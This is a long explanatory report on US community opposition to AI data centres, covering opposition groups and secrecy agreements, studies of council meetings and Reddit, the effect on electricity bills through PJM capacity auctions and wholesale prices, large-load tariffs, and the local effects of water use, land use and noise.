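Most opposition groups form around one project, with no legal structure and little money, and organise through social media, petitions and word of mouth. Many use local Facebook groups, even though Facebook's owner is building some of the largest data centres. They usually write letters and fill the public comment period at council meetings. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data centre business of the property firm JLL, told Fortune that opposition was becoming "a huge problem" and that opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put up yard signs against seven or eight of his recent deals.

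Virginia's groups were among the first to join forces. Elena Schlossberg's Coalition to Protect Prince William County, which had begun with the 2014 power line, formed the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition in 2023 with the Piedmont Environmental Council, the Sierra Club and others. Schlossberg wanted "a clearinghouse for all the information", according to Route Fifty's *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide* (2025). By early 2025 the coalition was coordinating 41 organisations. Its larger members had paid staff and could afford to sue, unlike most new Facebook groups.

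Groups elsewhere could then borrow methods that had already worked. In Peculiar, Missouri, a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar fought a $1.5 billion project, and in October 2024 the city blocked it by removing data centres from its zoning code. National organisations now publish guides to such methods. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* explains how a town can ban data centres, pause them or restrict them through setbacks and minimum distances. Residents who have never read a zoning code can take proposals from these guides to their council.

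Data Center Watch's first report counted 142 opposition groups in a search of the 28 states where the big companies were planning large data centres. It had found 396 by the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but only ten more by June. Wider searching must account for some of the growth, and the total includes groups that oppose power plants or transmission lines as well as data centres.

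Petitions grew even faster. The first report counted about 31,000 signatures on 23 petitions since 2022. In the second quarter of 2026, one petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000, over a third of all the signatures Data Center Watch counted that quarter. Anyone can sign online, so many signers may live far from the site. On 18 July 2026, opponents held a nationwide day of protest, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

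People on the left and right have both opposed data centres, often for different reasons. Data Center Watch found that activists on the left tended to stress the environment and those on the right tax breaks, while both worried about the power grid. Of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts, 55% were Republicans and 45% Democrats, so a local campaign can usually recruit allies from both parties. Developers were proposing more of the large projects in Republican states, so the higher Republican share doesn't mean that Republicans are more hostile.

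In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill for a national moratorium in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced an identical one in June, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Both are on the left, but some politicians on the right were also critical of the industry. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who is on the right, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren both complained that a handful of technology companies had too much power.

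State legislators filed more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria, but most of these failed. Virginia's legislature killed a one-year moratorium proposed by a Democrat who represents Loudoun County. South Dakota passed a law that stops the state from limiting local governments' power to regulate or ban data centres, according to MultiState, which tracks legislation. Until New York's pause in July, opponents therefore had more success with town and county governments. As E&E News' *Coming to a county near you* pointed out, this is awkward for the companies, which now have to deal with hundreds of councils instead of a few dozen statehouses.

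### Anger at secret negotiations

Non-disclosure agreements have given opponents a grievance that people can understand without technical knowledge. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centres had signed them. Residents who learn that their officials knew about a project for months and had promised to keep it secret may distrust what those officials later say about water or electricity bills.

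In June 2025 Pima County, Arizona, approved the sale and rezoning of 290 acres for a data centre called Project Blue, while officials who had signed non-disclosure agreements declined to name the company behind it. The following month local journalists found a county document that named Amazon as the company. The developer needed the city of Tucson to annex the site so that it could get city water. Crowds filled the public meetings, and in August the city council voted unanimously against annexation.

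Companies have sensible reasons for some secrecy. A landowner who hears that Amazon or Google is the buyer will ask for more money, and competitors can learn where a company plans to expand. Officials say they would lose projects to other counties if they refused to sign nondisclosure agreements. These arguments are good while a company is still choosing a site, but much weaker once it has the land under contract, and they hardly justify hiding how much water it will use. Some states have begun to restrict the agreements, according to Data Center Watch.

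### What people say at council meetings and on Reddit

*Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026) provides the best evidence on the local debates. The three political scientists collected transcripts of nearly 150,000 local government meetings held in 48 states between 2007 and 2026, and searched them for terms such as "data center" and "server farm". They found 1,707 meetings that discussed data centres and divided the relevant parts into about 10,000 passages of ten sentences each. A language model then labelled each passage by topic, speaker and tone (positive, negative or neutral).

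The share of meetings that discussed data centres rose from less than 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% by spring 2026. Attention to casinos, drug treatment clinics and sports arenas, which residents also often oppose, stayed roughly flat over the same period. Land use, infrastructure, electricity and water came up most often, each in about 25% to 40% of the meetings on data centres. Noise and traffic came up in 10% to 15%. Speakers mentioned data centres in other cities more often than they mentioned noise or taxes, and mostly negatively, which fits the idea that communities were learning from each other's disputes.

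Rauh and colleagues also found that officials were much more positive about data centres than residents were. The share of positive passages exceeded the share of negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points where only officials spoke about data centres, but negative passages exceeded positive ones by about 60 points where members of the public did most of the talking. Speakers were most positive about economic development.

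The gap is too large to dismiss, but it describes only the people who attend. Residents with no strong view rarely go to council meetings, and a controversial project attracts more speakers and angrier ones. The paper's title also slightly overstates its results. The data show that discussion of data centres grew about tenfold, but the paper does not compare its tone from year to year, so the debate could have grown simply because developers proposed more projects.

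The model's labels were also imperfect. They matched the researchers' labels for tone in 76% of the 128 hand-labelled passages, though the model seldom labelled opposition as support. It may have been less accurate on the rest, because the researchers had also given it those 128 passages as examples.

In November 2026, Koyama and colleagues looked at a different public, users of the discussion site Reddit. They collected 798 posts about data centres, along with 102,328 comments. The posts span more than a decade, but about four-fifths date from January 2025 to January 2026. A language model classified 31% of the posts as against data centres, 12% as in favour and 57% as taking no position. Posts against attracted about 8.5 times as many comments in total as posts in favour. The gap between the two sides widened over the 86 weeks the researchers tracked it.

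The researchers then grouped the opposing posts by argument:

| Main argument | Share of opposing posts |
|---|---|
| Use of scarce water and electricity | 43% |
| Contested approvals and secrecy | 34% |
| Political calls for a pause | 13% |
| Who benefits and who pays | 8% |

The 34% is weaker evidence of anger at secrecy than it looks, because the category is broader than its name. Its most typical words include "power", "electricity", "grid" and "tax", and the researchers' quoted example is about a Canadian province that courted a data centre while warning of power shortages. The researchers also grouped the model's short explanations of the posts, not the posts, so the themes may partly reflect how the model writes.

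Other choices make the opposition look larger or smaller. The researchers counted news of a rejected project as a post against data centres, whatever the person sharing it thought. They classified posts but not individual comments, so some of the 43,946 comments under opposing posts may well defend data centres. They could use only 12 of the 96 favourable posts to identify reasons for support, because the rest fitted no clear theme or did not seem favourable after all. Reddit's users are not representative of the towns where companies build data centres, as Koyama and colleagues acknowledge, and some posts come from other countries. The study is much more useful for showing the range of arguments people make online than for estimating how many people hold them.

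### Threats and violence

A few people have gone beyond protest. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city-county councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "No data centers". Gibson had supported a data centre that a city commission had approved for his district days earlier. He and his young son were at home but were not hurt.

One shooting can't show how common such threats are. American local officials were already facing harassment over elections, schools and public health rules, so it's hard to tell how much data centres have added to it. Nearly all opponents have kept to hearings, petitions, lawsuits and votes.

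## Do data centres raise household electricity bills?

Electricity was one of the most common subjects at council meetings about data centres, and in 2026 candidates of both parties blamed the centres for rising bills. In PJM, data centres have raised the cost of supplying households since June 2025. Nationally, their effect on bills up to 2024 was probably close to zero. Researchers seem to disagree more than they do, because they have measured different prices in different places and years.

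### How new demand can raise or lower a bill

A grid operator normally runs the cheapest power plants first. When demand rises, it has to start more expensive ones, and the most expensive plant running sets the wholesale price for all of them. A data centre that runs day and night therefore raises the price of everyone's electricity. The size of the increase depends on which plants are still idle. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, put the average running cost in 2025 at about $47 per megawatt-hour for a gas-fired unit and $356 for an oil-fired one. A little extra demand hardly changes the price while similar gas plants stand idle, but it can raise the price sharply on an evening when only oil-fired plants are left.

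The same demand can also lower bills, because it spreads a utility's fixed costs over more sales. Suppose again that a utility collects 10 cents per kilowatt-hour on annual sales of 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and that all of its $1 billion in costs are fixed. When a data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price per kilowatt-hour falls if serving it costs less than $200 million a year and rises if it costs more.

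Both effects can happen at once. Say the data centre adds only $100 million in fixed costs, which brings the average down to about 9.2 cents. The utility also buys all its power on the wholesale market, where the data centre pushes the price from 4 cents to 5. Households save 0.8 cents on fixed costs but pay 1 cent more for power, so their rate rises by about 0.2 cents.

In this example the data centre has paid more than the cost of connecting it, but its neighbours still pay more. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, therefore distinguish between cost shifting, where a customer fails to pay the costs it causes, and a general rise in rates. They work for the consultancy E3. An industry group, the Data Center Coalition, funded their paper and reviewed it before publication. The distinction is sound, but households face higher bills in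 either case.

### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM's capacity price has risen more than elevenfold. To set it, PJM forecasts how much electricity its region will need at the peak of a future year and adds a reserve. Power plant owners then offer their capacity in an auction, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Every plant it accepts gets the same price, which depends on the last offers needed to meet the total, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) explains. PJM is supposed to hold the auction three years ahead, so that investors have time to respond to a high price, but its recent auctions have all come less than two years ahead.

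PJM pays every supplier in its capacity auction the same price, so even a small shortage is expensive because it raises the price of all the capacity PJM buys. In the auction for the year starting in June 2026, PJM bought 134,311 megawatts at $329.17 per megawatt per day, or about $16.1 billion over the year. Each additional $10 per megawatt per day would have added about $490 million, nearly all of it for plants that were already running.

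PJM had plenty of spare plants when it held the auction for 2024/25, and the price across most of the region was only $28.92. In the next auction it jumped to $269.92. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to federal regulators and then agreed with PJM on a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175, according to S&P Global (2025). The cap varies slightly from year to year, and all three auctions since have ended at it. Regulators have extended the cap to 2029/30, and PJM scheduled the 2029/30 auction for December 2026.

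An independent firm, Monitoring Analytics, watches over PJM's markets. It estimates the data centres' part in each auction by working out what the total would have been without them:

| Year from June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Due to data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
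| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Data centres account for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total over the four auctions, or 46%, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). A widely repeated figure of 82% for the 2026 auction instead compares the $7.3 billion with what the auction would have cost without data centres, Utility Dive reported.

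The data centres' share has fallen since the first of these auctions, probably because the cap now limits how much they can add to the price rather than because they matter less. Modo Energy's *PJM's 2028/29 capacity auction* estimates that the price in the July 2026 auction would have reached $555 without a cap.

High prices are supposed to bring in new power plants, but so far they have brought few. In July 2026, new plants and upgrades to old ones supplied 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought, and PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target, according to PJM (2026). More plants may come, since they take years to build. In the meantime, most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants.

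### What the higher price costs a household

For a household that draws 2 kilowatts (0.002 megawatts) when regional demand peaks, capacity at $28.92 per megawatt-day costs $1.74 over 30 days (0.002 × $28.92 × 30). At $329.17 per megawatt-day, it costs $19.75, about $18 more.

This simplified calculation assumes that the household's supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price and passes on exactly the household's share, and it leaves out PJM's adjustment for reserves. Some suppliers have longer contracts, which delay the increase. Others own power plants and earn back in the auction much of what they spend there. PJM points out that, for these reasons, the auction total is not what customers pay. Bill increases in PJM have therefore varied widely between utilities.

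Applying the monitor's 45% share to the $19.75 gives about $9 a month due to data centres. That is slightly too high, since some of the $7.3 billion pays for capacity the data centres use themselves. The monitor also estimates that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price from January to July 2026 through the capacity market alone, or 9% of that price (Utility Dive, 2026). A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 for this. The two results aren't independent, because both use the monitor's estimates, but the second doesn't rely on my invented 2 kilowatts of peak demand.

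Not everyone accepts that data centres are the main cause. Beer and colleagues attributed about half of the price jump from $28.92 to $269.92 to growing demand, mostly from data centres, and the other half to power plant closures and changes to PJM's rules, such as giving gas and coal plants credit for less capacity. This is compatible with the monitor's 63%. In a market short of supply, removing either the data centres or the rule changes would have lowered the price a lot, so the shares overlap and need not add up to 100%.

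Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put most of the blame on PJM. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the grid, and they estimate that errors in PJM's modelling cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Even if they are right about the errors, the monitor may also be right about the data centres, because a mistake that makes supply look scarcer also makes each new data centre more expensive for everyone else.

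Capacity is still a fairly small part of the cost of power, making up about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, up from 6.5% the year before, according to Utility Dive (2026). The monitor says data centres have also raised energy and transmission costs, which the $9 a month does not include.

### Retail rates across the country

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) used data on 48 states from 2015 to 2024 and found that data centres lowered household rates for the country as a whole. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, and Bistline works at Watershed, a climate software company.

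Comparing states directly would be misleading because developers look for cheap electricity, so low rates may attract data centres instead of resulting from them. The researchers needed an instrumental variable, something that influences where data centres are built but does not otherwise affect electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the interstates, and data centres tend to be built near the cables.

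After adjusting for population and economic output, the researchers found that 10% more data centre capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4%. They describe this as a 3.5% fall for each doubling of capacity, but their formula implies about 2.4%.

The highway plan is a weak instrument, meaning it predicts data centre growth only loosely. Its F statistic, the usual measure of strength, was 7.9, and researchers generally want at least 10. Watten and colleagues used a test designed for weak instruments and could still rule out an increase in rates. The greater worry is that highways may affect electricity prices in some other way. Because the 1947 plan never changes, the researchers had to compare each state with others in its region rather than with its own past. States with long highways may have cheaper power for reasons unrelated to data centres, such as more open land for wind farms.

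Some of their other results suggest a smaller effect. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone, which had a much stronger instrument, was half as large as the one for the full decade and implies that rates fell by less than 3%. The paper nevertheless gives a 6% fall for those years, which matches the full-decade estimate. When the researchers looked at changes from one year to the next, they found no effect. They suggest that savings take time to appear, but there may also have been none.

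Simpler comparisons show no sign that data centres pushed up rates everywhere. Virginia's rates rose about as much as the national average, even though data centres use over 20% of its electricity. California had little data centre growth for its size, yet its rates rose nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfires. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states with growing demand tended to have smaller rate increases, though PJM was an exception, according to Beer and colleagues. These are correlations, so they can't show what Virginia's rates would have been without data centres.

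Beer and colleagues at Georgia Tech looked at counties instead of states, and report a small average increase in rates after a county's first data centre opened. Their study covers only some counties, and we may learn little from a first data centre about the clusters of very large ones that companies are building now.

Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no quantitative evidence that other customers had subsidised data centres. Some of the most favourable evidence came from E3's own studies. E3 found no cost shifting in a study for Virginia's legislature, and in another it calculated that Amazon data centres in four utility territories each paid an average of $3.4 million more than they cost to serve. Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School had warned in 2025 that utilities could hide subsidies in confidential contracts with technology companies. Beer and colleagues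 reply, fairly, that regulators normally review those contracts, but outsiders who can't read them have to trust that the regulators caught any subsidies.

### Wholesale prices so far, and by 2030

Kay and Taylor of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and Reaser of the University of California, Davis, studied wholesale energy prices, which extra demand should affect most directly. The Dallas Fed published their paper in March 2026. They modelled more than 3,000 fossil-fuel generating units and calculated the cheapest way to meet demand in every hour from 2021 to September 2025, then repeated the calculation without the data centres' demand.

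By late 2025, data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% on average, depending on how heavily they used their capacity. That was $0.50 to $2 per megawatt-hour, or 45 cents to $1.80 a month for a household using 900 kilowatt-hours. The increase varied widely by region. It was about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10%, in the region that includes Virginia and the Carolinas. In Texas, which has the second most data centres, it was under $1, probably because developers there have built many new power plants.

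The model assumes the same power plants would exist with or without data centres. Without data centres, some of those plants would probably have closed or never opened, so the real effect may be smaller than the estimate. The model also leaves out capacity prices and the cost of power lines, and the researchers say data centres could raise or lower fixed costs.

They also projected that wholesale prices in 2028 could be around 20% higher than with no data centres if companies complete about 60% of the data centres they have announced. If companies build them all and run them at full power all the time, prices could be 50% higher, though the researchers consider this highly improbable. Energy makes up about half of the retail price, so a 20% wholesale increase would add roughly 10% to household rates if nothing else changed.

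*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) simulated what would happen if companies built all 371 data centres they had announced in Texas, with a capacity of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. The researchers came from Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, and the US Department of Energy funded those from the laboratory. Unlike the Dallas model, theirs could add power plants, batteries and transmission lines, though in the main case it could add gas plants only where gas plants already stood.

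In the model, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour under 2023 weather conditions, or $16.40 more a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and new transmission for 32%. Under the weather conditions of other recent years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. For 2023, it fell to 0.92 cents when the model also allowed new gas plants next to the data centres, because less power had to travel over crowded lines.

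Zhou and colleagues make clear that these are not forecasts. Companies are unlikely to build everything they announce, but even with a quarter of the demand, the wholesale part of the increase fell only from 1.12 cents to 0.67. The simulation covers only May to October, when Texans use the most electricity. It also counts the cost of new transmission lines but not the savings to households when data centres help pay for existing ones.

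### How far the results fit together

| Research | Period | Area | What it measured | Effect of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2015–2024 | 48 states | Household rates | 0.4% lower for each 10% of added capacity |
| Kay and colleagues | 2021–September 2025 | 48 states | Wholesale energy price | 2% to 6% higher |
| Monitoring Analytics | June 2025–May 2029 | PJM | Cost of capacity | 46% of the total |
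| Zhou and colleagues | 2030 scenario | Texas | Household rates, May to October | 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour higher |

Timing explains much of the difference between these findings. Watten and colleagues' data stop at the end of 2024, before PJM's customers began paying the higher capacity price in June 2025. The researchers warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. Data centres have barely affected Texas prices so far but could raise them a lot by 2030, because only about 8 of the 38.9 gigawatts in the Texas simulation were already operating.

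The national estimates for retail and wholesale prices can also be reconciled. A wholesale increase of 2% to 6% would raise household rates by only 1% to 3%, since energy is about half of the price. Data centres also help pay for the other half. They used a little under 5% of the country's electricity in 2024, so if they had needed no new lines or plants, sharing the fixed costs with them would have lowered household rates by a little over 2%. Together, these rough figures suggest the overall effect was close to zero.

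They also make a 6% fall between 2019 and 2024 hard to believe. Sharing fixed costs could explain a fall of only about 1%, because data centres added only about half of their demand in those years. Watten and colleagues also argue that new power plants tend to be cheaper than old ones, but their estimate hardly changed when they accounted for new plants. Their evidence that data centres did not raise average rates before 2025 is much stronger than their evidence for a large saving.

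### Who pays if the demand never arrives?

Everything so far assumes that the data centres open and use the electricity. Suppose the earlier utility, with fixed costs of $1,000 million, spends another $300 million a year to serve a data centre. If the centre buys its 2 billion kilowatt-hours, the average rate rises from 10 cents to 10.8. If the company cancels after the utility has built the lines and power plants, the original customers have to cover the full $1,300 million, and their rate rises to 13 cents.

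Households in PJM already carry a similar risk, because the capacity auctions rely on forecasts. About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for ones that did not exist yet, according to Utility Dive. Many of them will never be built. Developers often ask several utilities for power while they look for a site, and most of the current requests may not lead to a data centre, as RTO Insider noted. Local opposition also gets some projects cancelled, which adds to the uncertainty.

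The forecasts can change quickly. PJM planned a one-time purchase, which it calls the backstop, to cover the shortfall of about 6,800 megawatts from its July 2026 auction. By November, utilities had cut their forecasts so much that PJM might need to buy only 630 megawatts, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Customers still owe the price PJM set in July using the higher forecasts, though lower forecasts might not have brought that price below the cap.

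### Large-load tariffs

Utilities and regulators have tried to limit this risk with large-load tariffs. Beer and colleagues counted at least 38 new ones between 2018 and 2026, of which 30 came in the last two years. The terms vary, but a typical tariff has some of these:

- a minimum charge, often for 70% to 90% of the power the customer has reserved, whether or not it uses it
- a contract of 5 to 15 years or more, with a fee for leaving early
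- payment in advance for the substations and lines that only this customer needs
- a deposit or other security in case the company goes bankrupt

A minimum charge also discourages developers from reserving power they may not need, which should improve the forecasts.

Most of these tariffs are too new for anyone to know how well they will work in a downturn. One weakness is that power lines last much longer than the contracts. Zhou and colleagues spread the cost of new transmission over 40 years, so a data centre that leaves after 15 could leave other customers with much of the bill.

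Tariffs also do little about wholesale prices. A utility can charge a data centre for every wire and transformer it needs, but the data centre's demand still raises the market price that everyone pays. In the Texas simulation, higher wholesale prices accounted for about two-thirds of the cost to households. When Zhou and colleagues exempted data centres from transmission costs, the increase for households went from 1.64 cents to 1.87. Letting developers build gas plants beside the data centres made a much bigger difference.

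### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026 seven technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centres' demand for energy and infrastructure. The pledge is broader than most tariffs because it seems to cover market prices for electricity as well as grid costs. But it is voluntary, and households can rely on it only where regulators turn it into enforceable tariffs or contracts. Two weeks after the signing, Kay and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain how such commitments would work in practice.

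Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. A company can pay its own bills in full, but PJM buys capacity for everyone in the same auction, so the data centres' demand raises the price for households too. Bowring wants data centres to arrange their own power supply. For those that can't, PJM would hold a separate auction and sign 15-year contracts. Households would then no longer pay for capacity bought for data centres that might never open.

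PJM has not adopted a separate auction of this kind, but it wants large customers to pay for the backstop. When it sent the plan to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in the summer, it said that success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In September, the commission accepted only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). The Department of Energy then urged PJM to make large new users pay for the power plants and lines they need.

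In October the commission also rejected most of a separate PJM plan, which would have let it cut power to large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. The commission objected that this interfered with the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM submitted a revised backstop plan on 29 October, with new rules for dividing the costs, and hopes to start buying on 1 March 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*). Even if the commission approves it, the prices from the four earlier auctions will stay in force until the end of May 2029.

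## What do neighbours lose in land, water and quiet?

Higher wholesale electricity prices spread across a region, but noise, exhaust and heavy water use mostly affect people nearby. The harm depends on the site's design. A data centre that uses air cooling and grid power may cause its neighbours fairly little trouble, while one with dozens of gas turbines can pollute the air for miles.

### Farmland and house prices

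Developers are taking data centres to places with little experience of them. Pew Research Center found that in February 2026, 87% of operating centres were in urban areas, but 67% of planned ones were in rural areas. Of the planned centres, 39% were in counties that had no data centres, and nearly half were in the South. Pew counted more than 1,500 planned centres, but many may never open because the count includes land that companies are holding for later.

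Data centres pose little threat to the country's food supply. Suppose all 1,500 centres were built on farmland and took 500 acres each, which is more than Project Blue in Arizona would need. They would cover 750,000 acres, or less than 0.1% of the roughly 880 million acres that Americans farm. The country lost about 20 million acres of farmland between 2017 and 2022, before most of the AI boom.

The loss can still be serious locally. About 40% of American farmland is rented, so the owner may sell for a very good price while the farmer who works the land gets nothing. Land that has been built on is also unlikely to be farmed again.

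In Springdale, Pennsylvania, some houses are roughly 100 feet from the edge of a proposed 47-acre data centre site, according to States Newsroom's *‘We don’t want it’* (2026). People living that close reasonably fear that their houses will lose value, but the evidence for a general fall in prices is weak. Residents of Southaven, Mississippi, have alleged in court that noise from a power plant serving AI data centres lowered their home values, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. A good test would compare sale prices at different distances from a data centre, before and after its announcement. It would also need to separate the effect of noise from that of developers bidding for more land, which can raise prices.

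### How cooling uses water

A data centre's water needs depend mainly on whether it uses evaporative cooling, the kind with cooling towers. Evaporating one litre removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing each kilowatt-hour takes roughly 1.5 litres. The industry average is about 1.8 litres, according to a presentation published by the Water Resources Research Center (2026) at the University of Arizona. At that rate, a 50-megawatt centre running at full load uses 90,000 litres an hour, or about 570,000 gallons a day.

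A closed loop works more like a car radiator. The same liquid circulates between the chips and the outside of the building, where fans blow air over the pipes. The operator needs water only to fill the loop and occasionally flush it.

The drawback is that when the outside air is too warm, the operator has to run chillers, large refrigeration machines that use more electricity than a cooling tower. This happens mostly on summer afternoons, when the grid is already strained. Piping liquid directly to the chips reduces the need for chillers because the liquid can be fairly warm and still cool them, though this helps less in a desert.

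Generating that extra electricity can use water too. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centres used about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity used about 211 billion. A town that insists on dry cooling may therefore save its own water while a power plant elsewhere uses more.

Claims that data centres are draining the nation's water are wrong, at least so far. American data centres use seventeen billion gallons a year, about as much as the country's farms draw for irrigation in four hours. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that most data centres in the state used no more water than a large office building, although a few used far more.

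Data centres draw on the same local water supply as their neighbours, so their share of national water use can understate the local effect. In The Dalles, Google used more than a quarter of the city's supply. In a dry basin, everyone may pump from the same aquifer, which rain refills slowly. Evaporative cooling needs the most water in the hottest months, when farms and households do too.

### Project Jupiter

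Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data centre complex, in the desert of Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Its developers bought a sod farm's right to pump 2,400 acre-feet of water a year, according to Fortune (2026). An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons. Since then, residents have heard several very different figures for how much the project will use:

| Figure | Amount | In acre-feet |
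|---|---|---|
| The farm's water right | about 2.1 million gallons a day | 2,400 a year |
| Early estimate for the campus and its power plant | 40,000 gallons a day | 45 a year |
| Estimate reported in early 2026 | nearly 1 million gallons a day | about 1,100 a year |
| Oracle's figure in June 2026 | about 11 million gallons to fill the systems | 34, once |

The early estimate came from the project's backers, who told Microgrid Knowledge that the campus and the power plant would each use 20,000 gallons a day. After a newspaper reported the much higher figure, Oracle replaced its planned gas turbines, which needed a lot of water, with fuel cells. These make electricity from gas without burning it. Oracle (2026) said the data centre's own cooling loop would need about 2.5 million gallons once, plus a small amount for upkeep. The 11 million gallons also include water for the fuel cells.

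These figures are plausible for a closed loop. A one-gigawatt campus using evaporative cooling at the industry's average rate would need about 11 million gallons a day, far more than the farm's water right allows. The state engineer, Elizabeth Anderson, told reporters that the project was reusing an existing right and would not take water away from farmers, according to WNYC's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*. That is a good argument, but the farm may have pumped less than its right allowed, and some irrigation water soaks back into the ground.

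Residents still had reason to doubt what they were told. The Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use* reports that the developers had also indicated the power plant would produce 700 to 900 megawatts, then applied for air permits for up to 2,800. Writing for Oracle in *We’ve Overhauled Project Jupiter’s Power Plan*, Robin (2026) acknowledged that people were asking how they could believe a company whose story had changed, and called it "a fair question". Published meter readings would let residents check the company's claims once the centre is running.

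The fuel cells would save water but still emit about 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, compared with about 14 million from the turbines, according to Oil & Gas Watch. Other users are also adding to the region's demand for water. El Paso, just across the Texas border, has allowed Meta to use up to 1.5 million gallons a day at a data centre there.

### Project Blue and recycled water

Beale Infrastructure, the developer of Project Blue, first planned to cool its data centres near Tucson with water. They would have used more water than four golf courses and more electricity than any other customer of the local utility, according to Smith (2025), in *Tucson deal*.

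Beale responded to concerns about water by proposing to use treated wastewater. In a presentation to residents, Beale Infrastructure (2025) offered to spend over $100 million on bringing this reclaimed water to that side of the city, including a pipeline of about 18 miles. The project would have taken 6% of the city's reclaimed water. Beale also promised to be "net water positive" by paying for projects that replaced at least as much water as it used.

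Recycled water spares the drinking supply, but using it in a data centre leaves a city less for parks or for refilling the aquifer. Beale would also have needed drinking-quality water for the first two years, according to This Is Tucson. A promise to replace water helps neighbours only if the replacement reaches the same aquifer at about the same time.

After the city council refused to annex the site in August 2025, Beale switched to an air-cooled closed loop. Filling it could take one to three million gallons of water, which manufacturers recommend changing every five to ten years. Amazon, the expected operator, withdrew after the change, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). The developer carried on and said it was confident of finding another customer.

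Opponents had therefore removed most of the water use without stopping the project. This suggests that a council that controls the water supply can get a better design by refusing the first one. The new design did not reduce the electricity the site would need, and dry cooling probably increased it.

### Noise

Most of a data centre's noise comes from the fans and chillers that remove its heat, and they run day and night. Air cooling usually needs more fans, so a design that saves water can be louder. Diesel generators add noise during tests and power cuts, and on-site gas turbines can add it all the time.

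Decibels are a poor guide to how annoying data centre noise is. The scale is logarithmic, and an increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud. The usual measure, the A-weighted decibel or dBA, approximates the sensitivity of the human ear and gives little weight to low-pitched sound. It also doesn't capture the character of a noise. WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, pointed out that a harp, a chatty office and a leaf blower can all measure 80 decibels.

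Some widely shared noise figures are even less informative. *Noise & Infrasound*, a guide to data centre noise published by the small city of Linn Valley, Kansas, discusses a viral claim of "96 decibels, 24 hours a day". It explains that such a figure is useless without the distance from the machine, the decibel scale used, and whether it was a peak or an average. A generator that measures 96 decibels up close may be a problem for the workers beside it but barely audible in the next street.

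The noise in Southaven is real, however. The power plant there belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. One evening in November 2025, a Mississippi Today reporter recorded a loud, constant hum at homes half a mile away. The mayor said it was mostly construction noise that would end within days. Residents were still complaining in January, and one called life at home "torture", according to the Mississippi Free Press.

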